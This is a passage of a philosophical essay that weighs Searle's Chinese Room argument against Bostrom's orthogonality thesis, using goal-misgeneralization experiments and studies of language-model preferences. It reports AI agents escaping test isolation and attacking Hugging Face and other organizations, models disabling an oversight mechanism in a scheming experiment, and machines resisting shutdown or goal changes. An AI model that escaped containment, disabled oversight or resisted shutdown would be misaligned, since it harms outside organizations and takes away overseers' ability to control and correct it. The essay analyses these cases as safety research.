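The other possibility is that very high intelligence requires the same algorithms as consciousness. A machine without consciousness would then be safe because it wasn't capable enough to be a serious threat. MIRI also says that nobody understands consciousness well enough to rule this out. This possibility would give Searle's conclusion some support, but he can't easily use it, because he has accepted that a program might match human behaviour without having a mind.

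A newer argument for the importance of consciousness concerns whether a machine believes it is conscious. Hoel (2026), in *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)*, proposes designing AI systems so that no plausible theory of consciousness could apply to them. A machine with good reason to believe it wasn't conscious would have no self-centred moral reason to resist being switched off, whereas one that believed it was conscious might decide that its own welfare mattered more than ours. Hoel worries particularly about an AI that sees itself as a "utility monster", a being that gains so much more happiness from resources than anyone else that a strict utilitarian would give it everything.

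This would remove one reason for a machine to resist being switched off, but not the one that worried Bostrom, which is that a machine can't complete its task once it is off. Hoel accepts that a non-conscious machine might still resist for the sake of some greater good, and that alignment and safety problems would remain.

Hoel's argument also supports Searle less than it first appears to. Hoel says that today's AI systems may already lack consciousness, but that we get none of the benefits without proof. In his argument, the machine's justified belief that it isn't conscious would make it safer. Searle thought that the lack of consciousness itself protects us, whether or not anyone, including the machine, knows about it.

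### What we owe the machine, and who is to blame

Even if consciousness made no difference to how dangerous a machine was, it would still matter to how we should treat it. MIRI argues that we don't need to know whether a bear is conscious to predict what it will do, but if it is, we have a reason to treat it well for its own sake. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) says that if AI systems can suffer, we can wrong them. It cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's call for a worldwide ban, until at least 2050, on research that risks creating artificial consciousness. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) recommends asking about valence, roughly whether a system's states are good or bad for it, arguing that this is easier to assess than consciousness.

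Beliefs about whether machines can feel can affect safety indirectly, because people who thought a machine might suffer might hesitate to protect themselves from it. Hoel mentions retiring old models, resetting their memories and testing them in simulated hostile situations, all of which are easier to justify if the models feel nothing.

Searle's distinction between real and apparent motives also matters when we ask who is to blame. If a murderer programs a robot to kill, the murderer is guilty. We can't sensibly accuse the robot of malice if it has no mind, and blaming it makes no more sense than blaming a gun. If the robot were conscious and had decided to kill for reasons of its own, we could at least ask whether it was guilty too.

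But people can be responsible for harm that neither they nor their machines wanted. The SEC charged Knight Capital with violating its market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls on the orders they send, and the firm agreed to pay $12 million. Before the market opened that morning, the firm's system had sent staff 97 emails that identified an error. Knight Capital hadn't designed the emails as alerts, so staff generally didn't read them, and nobody acted on them that day.

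## Whether a machine's aims are only those of its designers

P4 concerns machines that endanger us "all by themselves", in Searle's words. In a passage that MIRI quotes, he explains why he thinks computers never act that way: "We design them to behave as if they had certain sorts of psychology". His point is partly that computers lack the psychology and partly that people designed the behavior. A chess program plays to win because its programmers wanted a program that would win, and Searle had said that Kasparov's real opponents were the people who built Deep Blue.

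In the best version of this argument, a machine's purposes come from people, as the meaning of printed words does. If the machine does harm, then either somebody wanted the harm, like the murderer who programs killer robots, or somebody made a mistake, like an engineer who leaves the river out of a factory's score. Either way, we can trace the harm back to a person. This version accounts for accidents, which P4 alone doesn't seem to cover. When a bridge collapses, we blame the engineers and don't look for a goal in the bridge, and on this view we should treat computers the same way.

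### Blame, origin and control

The phrase "all by themselves" conflates three questions: who is responsible for what a machine does, where its aim came from, and whether anyone can predict or stop it. Answering one doesn't answer the others. A skier who ignores a warning and sets off an avalanche is responsible for it, but the avalanche has no aim and nobody can stop it. Searle's killer robots get their aim from a murderer, who may be no more able than anyone else to stop them. A program that plays a video game may develop an aim that nobody gave it and still be harmless, because anyone can close the program.

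Searle's argument is useful for assigning responsibility. If machines have no minds, only people and their companies can be to blame. But knowing whom to blame doesn't protect anyone while the harm is happening. Someone has to foresee the harm or be able to stop it, and the argument covers neither.

The word "autonomy" is also used in two senses. Searle denied that computers have autonomy, by which he meant a will of their own. MIRI, describing the future that Bostrom fears, expects AI to become "increasingly autonomous and opaque to human inspection" as it gets better at planning. A machine is autonomous in this second sense if it takes many steps that no person checks, which it can do without a will.

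The examples so far have mostly favoured Searle on where aims come from. Russell compares badly specified machines to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for and not what he wanted, but the wish was still his own. In the same way, a badly specified machine has an aim that a designer wrote down, perhaps carelessly. Machines that learn, however, often have aims that no designer specified.

### What training leaves open

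Deep Blue's programmers could say why it valued a queen. A trained system instead gets its behaviour from a neural network, a very large set of numbers called weights that start out more or less random. As the system attempts a task, a training program scores the results and changes the weights slightly to make whatever scored well more likely next time. After millions of rounds, the system may be very good at the task. The programmers have written the scoring rule and the procedure for changing the weights, but nobody has written an instruction specifying what to pursue.

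Suppose, for example, that an agent in a game can step left or right. It scores each step, adding *w*₁ points for moving nearer to a coin and *w*₂ points for moving nearer to the right-hand end of the level, and subtracting the same amounts for moving away. It then takes the step with the higher score. In training, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so a step right scores *w*₁ + *w*₂ and a step left scores −(*w*₁ + *w*₂). The agent gets the coin whenever *w*₁ + *w*₂ is above zero. If somebody later puts the coin behind the agent, a step left scores *w*₁ − *w*₂, and the agent goes back for the coin only if *w*₁ is greater than *w*₂.

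| *w*₁ (coin) | *w*₂ (right-hand end) | In training | With the coin behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Gets the coin | Gets the coin |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Gets the coin | Gets the coin |
| 0 | 1 | Gets the coin | Walks away from it |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | Gets the coin | Walks away from it |

All four agents earn full marks in training. An agent with the weights in the last row counts a step towards the coin as a loss, but nobody could tell this from its training score. The scoring rule is what the designers intended, so they haven't made Midas's mistake, but it doesn't determine which of the four agents they get.

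### The coin and the right-hand wall

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports this happening in CoinRun, a game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns any. During training, the researchers always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agent on levels where the coin could be anywhere the agent could reach. The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

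They call this goal misgeneralization. The agent kept its skills but used them for something else. If its skills had failed, it would have died or got stuck. It may still pick up many coins that lie on its way. *CoinRun* (2023) repeats the experiment with an agent trained on 100,000 levels. This agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The small difference could come simply from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

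Anyone who says that the agent "was going right" has to meet the worry from earlier sections that observers can read many goals into the same behaviour. Langosco and colleagues deal with it by comparing two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes. One treats the agent as pursuing some reward *R*, and gives the path the probability

*p*_agt(τ) = Σ_R *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*),

where *p*(τ | *R*) is the chance that an agent pursuing *R* would take that path and η(*R*) is how likely *R* seemed beforehand. The other explanation treats the agent as a device that follows fixed habits with no reward in view, and gives the path a probability *p*_dev(τ). Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the agent earns little of the intended reward in the new setting and *p*_agt is higher than *p*_dev on average. This is close to Dennett's test put into numbers, since it credits the agent with a goal only when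 doing so predicts its path better than leaving goals out.

The same reasoning shows why new situations are informative. If a coin-seeker would miss the coin in one new level out of 20, and an agent heading for the right-hand end would miss it in one out of two, then each missed coin multiplies by ten the odds that we have the second kind of agent rather than the first. In training, both kinds reach the coin equally often, so even a million successes there would not help us tell which kind we have.

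The agent might have been heading for a tall wall rather than just going right, but Langosco and colleagues ran further tests, which favoured going right. They also found that the part of the system that chose the moves had learned a direction, while the part that estimated future reward had learned a location. It's hard to say which of these was the machine's "real" aim, and a follower of Searle may cite that difficulty as support. But only the part that chose the moves determined where the agent went.

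In another of their experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. The test mazes contained a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, excluding cases where the red line was in its way. Choosing the gem was an error only if the designers had meant "line" and not "yellow thing". If people give machines their purposes, somebody must have had the purpose first. Here the agent preferred colour to shape, although the training had never required anyone to decide between them.

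A third agent had to collect keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which wasted time because the extra keys earned it nothing. It had learned to collect keys as a means of opening chests, but kept collecting them when it no longer needed more. Langosco and colleagues compare the agent to people, whom evolution selected for leaving descendants but who care more about food and love. We consider a man's love for his wife his own, even though natural selection produced it. Searle could answer that the man's love is conscious. That is a good reason to call it his desire, but the reason doesn't depend on how the love came about.

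These were small agents in simple games, and the failure was easy to correct. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it. Shah and colleagues replicated the failure in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of the level would look for them anywhere. So designers can often correct a learned aim, provided that they think of the situation that would reveal it. This is easy with a coin but much harder with a system that works in offices and on the open internet, because nobody can list beforehand all the ways those settings will differ from its training.

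None of this gives the agent desires in Searle's sense. The designers remain responsible for the agent, but they did not design it to run past the coin.

### What language models prefer

The language model behind a chatbot first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text. Further training then favours answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. If small agents can pick up unplanned aims from a game, a language model might pick some up from this training. One way to look for them is to ask the model what it would choose.

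In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave models many choices between two states of the world and checked whether the answers were consistent. For example, a model that prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* should not prefer *z* to *x*. Random choices among three outcomes would form such a cycle a quarter of the time. Larger models produced fewer cycles than smaller ones. Their answers also fitted a utility function more closely, meaning that one could give each outcome a number and predict that the model would usually pick the higher one. *Utility Engineering* calls these numbers a value system that guides the models' actions.

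Later work casts doubt on both the consistency and the guidance. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tests models with 100 "ladders", each a series of statements that rise by degrees. If saving ten trees is better than saving one, for instance, it should beat any alternative that saving one beats. The models' preferences did not reliably rise with the ladder, which suggests that a utility function can fit a fixed set of answers without there being stable values behind them. The paper also tentatively reports that, contrary to the trend with size, small models that learn by copying larger ones may be more coherent than the models they copy.

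Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences affect how well they work. They accepted that models give coherent answers about what they prefer, including some that their trainers never intended, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. They then offered each model its favourite outcomes in return for good work. In every task and with every model, the work was no better than when they offered outcomes the model had ranked low, or nothing at all.

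That result matters a good deal if a goal is an outcome that behaviour reliably brings about. A preference that shows up only when someone asks isn't a goal in this sense, even if it fits a formula neatly. A person can give consistent answers to a questionnaire about ideal holidays and never book one. Searle would have welcomed this point, since he thought that printing "I am conscious" was no evidence of consciousness, and printing "I prefer the first option" seems to be no better evidence of a goal.

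The experiment is limited because a model may have no reason to believe that a promise in a prompt will be kept, and a worker who ignores a bonus he doesn't believe in may still have many aims. A model with no general wishes of its own will still pursue the task somebody has given it, and the more serious question is what it will do to complete that task.

### Outside the test environment

In the summer of 2026, agents built on language models took steps nobody had asked for. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of testing environments and attacked other organizations. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations.

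OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* gives the company's account. OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity abilities, with reduced safeguards so that it could see the full risk. The models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems as well as Hugging Face's. OpenAI says the agents "were not instructed to target Hugging Face".

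Other cases were milder. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that went beyond their instructions while gathering information from federal websites. In one case, which did little harm, they took material that the Securities and Exchange Commission had already made public and posted it elsewhere on the internet, though nobody had told them to.

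Condon reports that OpenAI stopped training its latest models in September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing these incidents. It was the company's second halt in three months. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to "hit pause" again. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, lists safeguards that include isolating models during research and closely monitoring those in use inside the company.

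Searle's argument gives a good answer about who is responsible. The European Commission has sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic and may open formal investigations, which could lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. Stanciuc notes that the research exemption in the EU's AI Act poses a legal difficulty. One possible way round it is to treat the breaches as a failure to assess risks properly. The dispute is entirely about what people at the two companies did or failed to do, as Searle would have expected.

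The origin of the aim is less clear. Part of it came from people, who had given the agents a task and deliberately tested skills useful for breaking into computers. But the choice of Hugging Face as a target came from the agents' own processing, whether it was a step towards the assigned task or a habit from training that appeared in a new setting. The designers had put up barriers to prevent this behaviour, so Searle's phrase "We design them to behave as if" describes it poorly.

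People lost some control over these agents when the isolation failed, and outside organizations were harmed. But the companies could still investigate afterwards, and OpenAI could still halt training. The agents were a long way from a superintelligence that nobody can switch off. They do show that "no machine acts all by itself" can be true in the sense that people are responsible for what a machine does, even when nobody is supervising it.

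### Actors and chimpanzees

People who study such systems disagree about whether to say that they want things or scheme. In *Role play with large language models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds proposed describing them as playing roles instead. A model that has learned to continue human text can continue the lines of almost any character, and on their view a chatbot that pleads for its life is playing a part. They use the game of twenty questions to show how little may lie behind the part. The model answers questions about an object it has supposedly chosen. If someone regenerates its final reply, it may name a different object that fits the same answers, so it never had one in mind.

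Searle would have liked the comparison of a model to an actor, because an actor who plays Macbeth doesn't want to be king of Scotland. The comparison also suggests that some aims come from neither a designer's intentions nor a designer's mistakes. Stories and histories are full of people who lie, seize power and refuse to die, and a model trained on them can reproduce the pattern. The writers need not have had these aims themselves, since a novelist can invent a murderous computer without wanting anyone killed.

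The comparison with actors breaks down because a model's actions can affect the world outside the conversation. An actor playing Macbeth carries a blunt dagger, but when a model with access to email or a bank account sends a message in character, someone may receive it. Shanahan and his co-authors make this point too, and warn that an agent playing a character bent on survival could do real damage. If they are right about role play, a character that appears in one conversation may be gone in the next, so it is less likely to follow a single plan for months. But testers may also fail to bring the character out, and they will then approve the model without having seen how that character behaves.

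In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute argue that research on AI "scheming" repeats the errors of the 1970s, when psychologists tried to teach apes language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", many people took this for a new compound word. The excitement faded after Herb Terrace recorded his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. Nim's trainers had been prompting him without noticing, and his longest "sentence" was a string of 16 signs requesting an orange. Terrace's more mundane explanation was that Nim had learned to keep signing until he got the treat.

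Summerfield and colleagues want AI researchers to also consider mundane explanations, use control conditions and rely less on anecdotes. They criticize an experiment in which researchers told each model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. Some models disabled a mechanism for overseeing them. The goal can hardly be called the model's own, because the researchers typed it in, and Searle's idea of lent purposes fits it very well. The idea fits the sabotage less well, because the researchers only made the sabotage possible.

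Still, Summerfield and colleagues support Searle less than their tone suggests. They say they want better methods because they take the dangers seriously. They also accept that agents can already form goals nobody gave them, at least as steps towards a task. For example, an agent working on a coding problem may decide to download a software library without asking. The library ends up on the computer whether we call this a plan or a learned sequence. And while the scheming experiments used invented companies and emails, the Hugging Face breach affected a real company. This doesn't prove that the agents schemed against it, but the way somebody told the story afterwards can't explain the breach.

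### Quasi-desires

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes a vocabulary that both sides can use without settling their dispute. He describes language models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Roughly, a system has a quasi-desire for something if its behaviour makes sense when we interpret the system as wanting that thing. The prefix leaves open whether the system also has a real desire. Häggström's "z-" prefix served a similar purpose, but he introduced it on the assumption that the real desire was missing.

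Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the term "quasi-desire" applies too broadly. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, turned people's statements back into questions, so one could say that it quasi-desired to know more about them. Congdon feels that ELIZA and a modern language model differ in more than degree, and thinks that philosophers must eventually decide whether a model has real desires. ELIZA is a fair objection to quasi-desires as an account of minds, but it is less of a problem for using them to predict danger. Its supposed wish to know more predicts only that it will ask another question, and it had no other way to get an answer from a person who refused to give one.

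*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) takes a bolder view, defending ordinary talk of what language models know, believe and desire. It argues that a system doesn't need much to have these states, and that ordinary speech gives us some reason, open to correction, to attribute them. It is far more cautious about attributing consciousness. Searle would have rejected the claim about desire outright, since under P2 nothing can have a desire without being capable of consciousness. He could accept quasi-desires, though he might have thought the term overstated what he called "as-if".

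The two proposals, role play and the warnings about chimpanzees do not make a machine any safer, but a wrong description can make people less safe. Someone who believes that an agent only does what its designers intended may not watch it at all. If they believe instead that it hates its makers, they will watch for signs of hatred and may not notice when it is finishing a task in a way nobody considered.

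Chalmers also thinks the quasi-desires belong to a virtual entity tied to a single conversation and its memory, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. If he is right, closing the conversation ends that quasi-agent, but the weights that produced it remain, and the next conversation starts from the same weights.

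## Why the argument leaves the orthogonality thesis untouched

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were skilled, and they used their skill in a way their makers had tried to prevent. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, had given a general reason to think that an agent's skill does not determine its aims. He asks readers to picture a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, so that each point stands for a possible agent. His orthogonality thesis is that these are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", and that there could be an agent at nearly every point. A brilliant machine might aim to cure diseases or only to count the grains of sand on Boracay.

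By "intelligence" Bostrom means roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He chose this narrow meaning because some philosophers think that being rational includes having sensible ends. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. When he plans ahead, he prefers agony on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on a Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning, for example by scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays.

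The thesis has some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complicated goal, and a machine that could rewrite itself wouldn't stay intelligent for long if it urgently wanted to be stupid. The thesis is also only a claim about what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that people go from saying bad goals are possible to treating them as likely, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. That is a fair warning about how people use the thesis, but it gives no reason to think the thesis is false.

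To deny the orthogonality thesis, a critic must show that high intelligence excludes some goals or brings good ones with it. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung states this requirement in terms of abilities: the critic must show that a system needs particular final goals to have, or to learn, certain ways of solving problems.

### Would a brilliant machine see that killing is wrong?

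The most direct denial of the thesis relies on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. A superintelligent machine would be better than we are at discovering truths, so it would presumably discover these too. Once it understood that it ought not to kill people, it wouldn't want to kill them.

*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* puts the probability of moral realism at about 85 per cent. It adds that if realism is false, nothing matters, so it wouldn't be bad if everyone died. That might justify not minding what machines do, but it doesn't give us grounds to expect them to behave well.

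The denial requires moral internalism as well as realism, because realism alone allows that someone could know what they ought to do and not care. Internalism is the view that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without having some motivation to do it. Dung reports a 2020 survey of metaethicists, who study the foundations of ethics, in which about 65 per cent accepted or leaned towards realism and about 41 per cent internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably smaller.

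Dung grants both views. A professor might write excellent papers on why lying is wrong and still lie without a qualm. Internalists accept that such people exist, but they deny that the professor sincerely judges lying to be wrong, because a sincere judgement would give him some motivation not to lie. Similarly, if a superintelligence told us that killing is wrong and then turned everybody into paperclips, internalism would imply only that the machine hadn't made a genuine moral judgement, which, as Dung remarks, "is not comforting".

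In a related argument from 2012, Bostrom said that a machine might plan superbly yet lack the faculty needed to fully grasp the moral facts, even if anyone who did fully grasp them would act on them. He didn't rely on David Hume's doctrine that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act. A machine's beliefs about right and wrong might move it a little, but a stronger aim could outweigh them.

The philosopher Peter Railton makes a more empirical case. Drawing partly on the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, he suggests that learning to respond to what matters ethically and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other. A machine that became very intelligent would then tend to acquire moral abilities too. Railton doesn't claim that an immoral superintelligence is impossible, so his argument would make some combinations of intelligence and goals on Bostrom's graph rare but not impossible.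 Dung answers that a machine could have moral abilities without having moral goals. A con artist, for example, has to know what people find fair and what would hurt them, and uses that knowledge to cheat them.

### The soldier and the general

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis under Bostrom's definition of intelligence. They object that "intelligence" changes meaning partway through the argument that AI is dangerous. A superintelligence is assumed to outdo people at virtually everything of interest, which ought to include thinking about which goals are worth having. But orthogonality seems true only of a narrower skill, finding ways to reach a given goal.

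They compare a foot soldier, who is good at carrying out orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may see that losing a battle will help to win the war. A machine with only the soldier's kind of intelligence would stay inside its task, as a chess program is limited to the board, while one with the general's kind might ask whether the task was worth doing.

Müller and Cannon imagine a hugely improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. People who fear such machines suppose it would realize that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances, but not that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

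Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could certainly consider whether something matters more than Go, just as it could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese. It would reject both ideas, the first because an agent that cares only about winning judges how much something matters by whether it helps it win. It might well agree that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments many times over, but breaking them wouldn't make it lose any games.

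The same reasoning explains why a paperclip machine would usually keep its goal. Switching to protecting ecosystems would mean fewer paperclips, so it would refuse, just as the factory machine would prevent a change to its score. Häggström allows exceptions, such as a stronger machine that threatens to destroy the paperclip machine and every paperclip in reach unless it changes its goal, and promises to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. Changing its goal would then lead to more paperclips, so the paperclip machine would change it.

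This is a good answer for a machine with one fixed standard. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why such a machine couldn't replace its goal with a worthier one, Häggström said that any machine that did so must have had a different goal all along. That makes it true by definition that no machine abandons its final goal for a better one, but it doesn't show how many real machines would have such a goal. People often revise their aims, and the language models whose preferences didn't rise with the number of trees saved look more like people in this respect than like the paperclip machine. Häggström also admits that moral realism leaves some questions about his argument unsettled.

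Still, a machine that could change its aims wouldn't necessarily change them for the better. Müller and Cannon say that a superintelligent being might conclude that human extinction was ethically best, though they don't advocate this view and add that extinction might not involve harming anyone. They also accept that a machine with only the narrower skill could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

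### The thesis without mental words

Searle claims that computers literally have no intelligence and no motives, so he is rejecting the labels on Bostrom's axes. He doesn't claim that a very intelligent machine would be good, or that there is any goal it couldn't have. The internalist similarly refuses to say that the lying professor "judges" lying to be wrong. We can't predict from either refusal what the professor or the computer will do next.

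But if Searle is right about the labels, the orthogonality thesis may seem not to apply to computers at all. They would have no intelligence or goals to combine, so no computer would belong anywhere on the graph.

The orthogonality thesis would still apply to the conscious artificial brain that Searle thought possible, since that brain could have both intelligence and goals in the full sense. We can also restate the thesis for ordinary computers without mental words: for nearly any outcome, and nearly any degree of skill at bringing about outcomes in varied circumstances, there could be a system that brings about that outcome with that degree of skill.

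Bostrom allowed for this version in 2012, when he wrote that the thesis could hold for an "optimization process" so alien that nothing inside it clearly functioned as beliefs and desires. In *General purpose intelligence*, a defence of the thesis, Stuart Armstrong uses "superintelligence" to mean "superefficient algorithm" and thinks "efficiency" would be a better term than "intelligence". His criterion is whether a system can achieve its goals in general situations, even if its inner process matches nobody's definition of intelligence.

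To see why the restated thesis is plausible, suppose a program runs a farm by comparing three planting plans. One part of the program predicts the results of each plan, and another scores those results.

| Plan | Wheat (tonnes) | Skylark nests | Wheat + 2 × nests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 2 | 94 |
| B | 70 | 20 | 110 |
| C | 10 | 40 | 90 |

If the score is the amount of wheat, the program carries out plan A. If the score is the number of nests, it carries out plan C. If the score counts both, with each nest worth two tonnes of wheat, it carries out plan B. The predictions are the same in all three cases. The program picks the plan *p* for which *S*(*M*(*p*)) is highest, where *M* predicts the results and *S* scores them. If its engineers improve *M*, or let the program compare a million plans instead of three, it will get better at producing wheat or skylarks, whichever *S* counts.

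Few real machines separate skills from aims so neatly. Much of Deep Blue's knowledge of chess was in its scoring function, and a neural network acquires its skills and its aims from the same training. Dung treats it as an open question whether every scoring rule could train a system to do a wide range of complex tasks. A rule that almost never awards points, for example, gives a system very little to learn from. If only certain kinds of training can produce broad skill, this might limit the aims a broadly skilled system could have. But programs have become very good at collecting points in ways that make no sense, such as going in circles in a video game instead of playing it properly.

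These are real questions about how skill and outcomes go together, but Searle doesn't raise them. He accepted that a computer can get better results than a person, and the restated thesis is only about results. He could say that "skill" and "outcome" are our words and that we choose which outcomes to name, but the program will still sow the same fields.

### Nobody has a drive to file a tax return

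Searle's argument leaves instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give reason for the same intermediate steps, untouched for the same reason. Bostrom deliberately avoided describing it in terms of felt urges. Stephen Omohundro, who wrote pioneering papers on the subject, had spoken of the "basic drives" of advanced AI, but Bostrom thought the word "drives" suggested a tug that willpower might resist. He points out that a typical person has no drive to fill in a tax return, but people with all sorts of aims do it to avoid trouble.

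Stated without mental words, the claim is that under most scoring rules, the highest-scoring plans include keeping the machine running, gathering resources and leaving the scoring rule alone. There are exceptions. For example, a machine might score higher by changing its scoring rule in a way others could check, so that they would trust it to keep a bargain. Which plans score highest depends on the machine's abilities and surroundings, and none of Searle's four premises bears on that.

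### What the Chinese Room takes for granted

The claim that great skill at reaching outcomes requires consciousness would have threatened Bostrom's case. If that were true, and if P3 is right that running a program doesn't produce consciousness, no computer could become superintelligent just by running the right program. Searle could then have reassured his readers about dangerous computers without P4. The claim still wouldn't refute the orthogonality thesis, because conscious machines could have nearly any goal.

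Searle's earlier work put him in a poor position to make this claim. In his 1980 paper, he supposed that the man in the room gives answers as good as a native speaker's, and he kept this assumption when his critics proposed more capable machines. When they put the computer inside a robot that could walk about and hammer nails, Searle put the man inside the robot. The man doesn't know that some of the symbols he receives come from a camera, or that some of those he hands back move the robot's legs.

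His critics then imagined a robot that behaved just like a person and whose computer simulated every synapse of a human brain. Searle agreed that we would find it irresistible to credit this robot with a mind if we knew nothing more about it. But if we learned that a man inside produced its behaviour by following rules, we would regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". Searle made the same assumption in a 1999 summary quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*. There the program enables the man to pass the Turing Test, which requires a machine to converse so well that people take it for a human.

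Searle needs this assumption because he is attacking the inference from good performance to understanding, so he has to grant that the performance is good. If he had held that such answers require consciousness, the room's answers would be evidence that something in it was conscious, which is close to the systems reply. He could have added that no real program will ever perform so well, since he had only asked readers to imagine one, but the Chinese Room doesn't support that prediction.

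Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh noticed this in *AI prediction case study 3*, more than a year before the review. They observe that the thought experiment puts no limits on how well an AI can perform, so it seems useless for making predictions. They then try to draw some predictions from the intuitions behind it. One is that the AI of Searle's day would fail because its designers mistook labels for understanding. SHRDLU, an early program that moved toy blocks, had symbols named "red" and "block", but it couldn't apply these ideas outside its small world. That style of AI did decline. A reader objects that it failed because the real world was too complicated to write down in rules, and that Searle had said nothing about complexity.

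They also imagine two teams racing to pass the Turing Test, one writing ordinary software and the other building a machine from brain-like components. They predict that if understanding is hard to imitate without having it, the second team is more likely to win. They added that condition themselves, and it is very close to the claim Searle didn't make. No one has tested this prediction fairly. Today's chatbots use neural networks, which are loosely modelled on the brain, but they are still programs on ordinary chips, and no one has put comparable money into machines made of anything like neurons.

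Searle came close to making the missing claim in *Theory of Mind and Darwin's Legacy* (Searle, 2014), published the same year as the review. He argues there that consciousness is necessary for the higher functions of human and animal life. He says a conscious animal can combine an enormous number of simultaneous sensations with its memories and plans, and act in light of them all. Some people had told him that consciousness has no function, because we can imagine unconscious zombies doing everything we do. He replied that we can also imagine birds with rocket engines, and this doesn't show that wings have no function.

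This is a good reply as a point about evolution. But rockets fly without wings, so if consciousness helps us act intelligently as wings help a bird fly, engineers may be able to get similar results by quite different means. Searle's claim is about how nature works for "beings like us", and he doesn't extend it to machines.

### Does skill need consciousness?

Someone less committed to the Chinese Room could still make the claim, and it might be true. MIRI declined to rule it out because we don't know which cognitive problem consciousness evolved to solve, or which process it is a side effect of. Machines may need consciousness if it evolved because complex planning is impossible without it, but they may not if it arose from having a body to keep alive.

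Recent writers who stress biology give little support to the idea that unconscious machines must be weak. The neuroscientist Anil Seth opens his book *Being You* with a thought experiment, described in a review by Lundh (2026). Someone offers to replace your brain with a machine so similar that nobody could tell the difference from outside, but can't guarantee that you would still be conscious. The offer is worrying only if we can imagine the machine doing everything the brain did without being conscious.

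*Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room* places Seth between those who think consciousness depends only on a system's organization and those who think it may depend on specific biological mechanisms. The paper calls his view a form of "substrate flexibility", meaning that what a system is made of may matter, but living tissue need not be the only candidate.

Stibel (2026), in *From chemistry to cognition*, separates cognition from consciousness more sharply, treating them as distinct evolutionary lineages. Stibel thinks consciousness arises when an organism has to settle competing demands that affect its own survival, and traces the forerunners of consciousness to chemical regulation older than any nervous system. A machine could therefore become much cleverer without becoming conscious.

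*Can artificial systems become conscious?* considers the possibility that no algorithm can fully capture conscious experience. It argues that even then, a machine might reproduce complex behaviour and have a detailed model of itself without experiencing anything. Searle would have liked much of this. But the more firmly someone separates consciousness from intelligence, the less reason they have to expect a machine without consciousness to be incapable.

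### From Go to Hugging Face

Müller and Cannon call game-playing programs such as AlphaGo superintelligent, though only within their games. They ask how a program that knows only its game could begin to take the rest of the world into account. Agents built on language models are less limited. The ones that escaped from OpenAI's test environment had no list of legal moves to choose from, and had to find a way past its controls and then into another company's systems.

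A break-in of this kind takes at least some planning and means-ends reasoning. Anyone who thinks that such skill requires consciousness must now say that these agents are conscious. Searle couldn't have said so, because they are programs running on ordinary electronics, and he thought such programs could not be conscious. His followers therefore have to accept that a machine can have this much skill without being conscious.

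They might answer that consciousness matters only for broader judgement, such as seeing that a task is no longer worth doing. The general in Müller and Cannon's comparison is good at this, and Searle thought consciousness helps animals do something similar.

This may be right, but it is too weak a claim to threaten Bostrom's thesis. It is consistent with a program without consciousness becoming extremely good at a task, and Bostrom was worried about just such a very capable machine that doesn't evaluate whether its task is worth doing.

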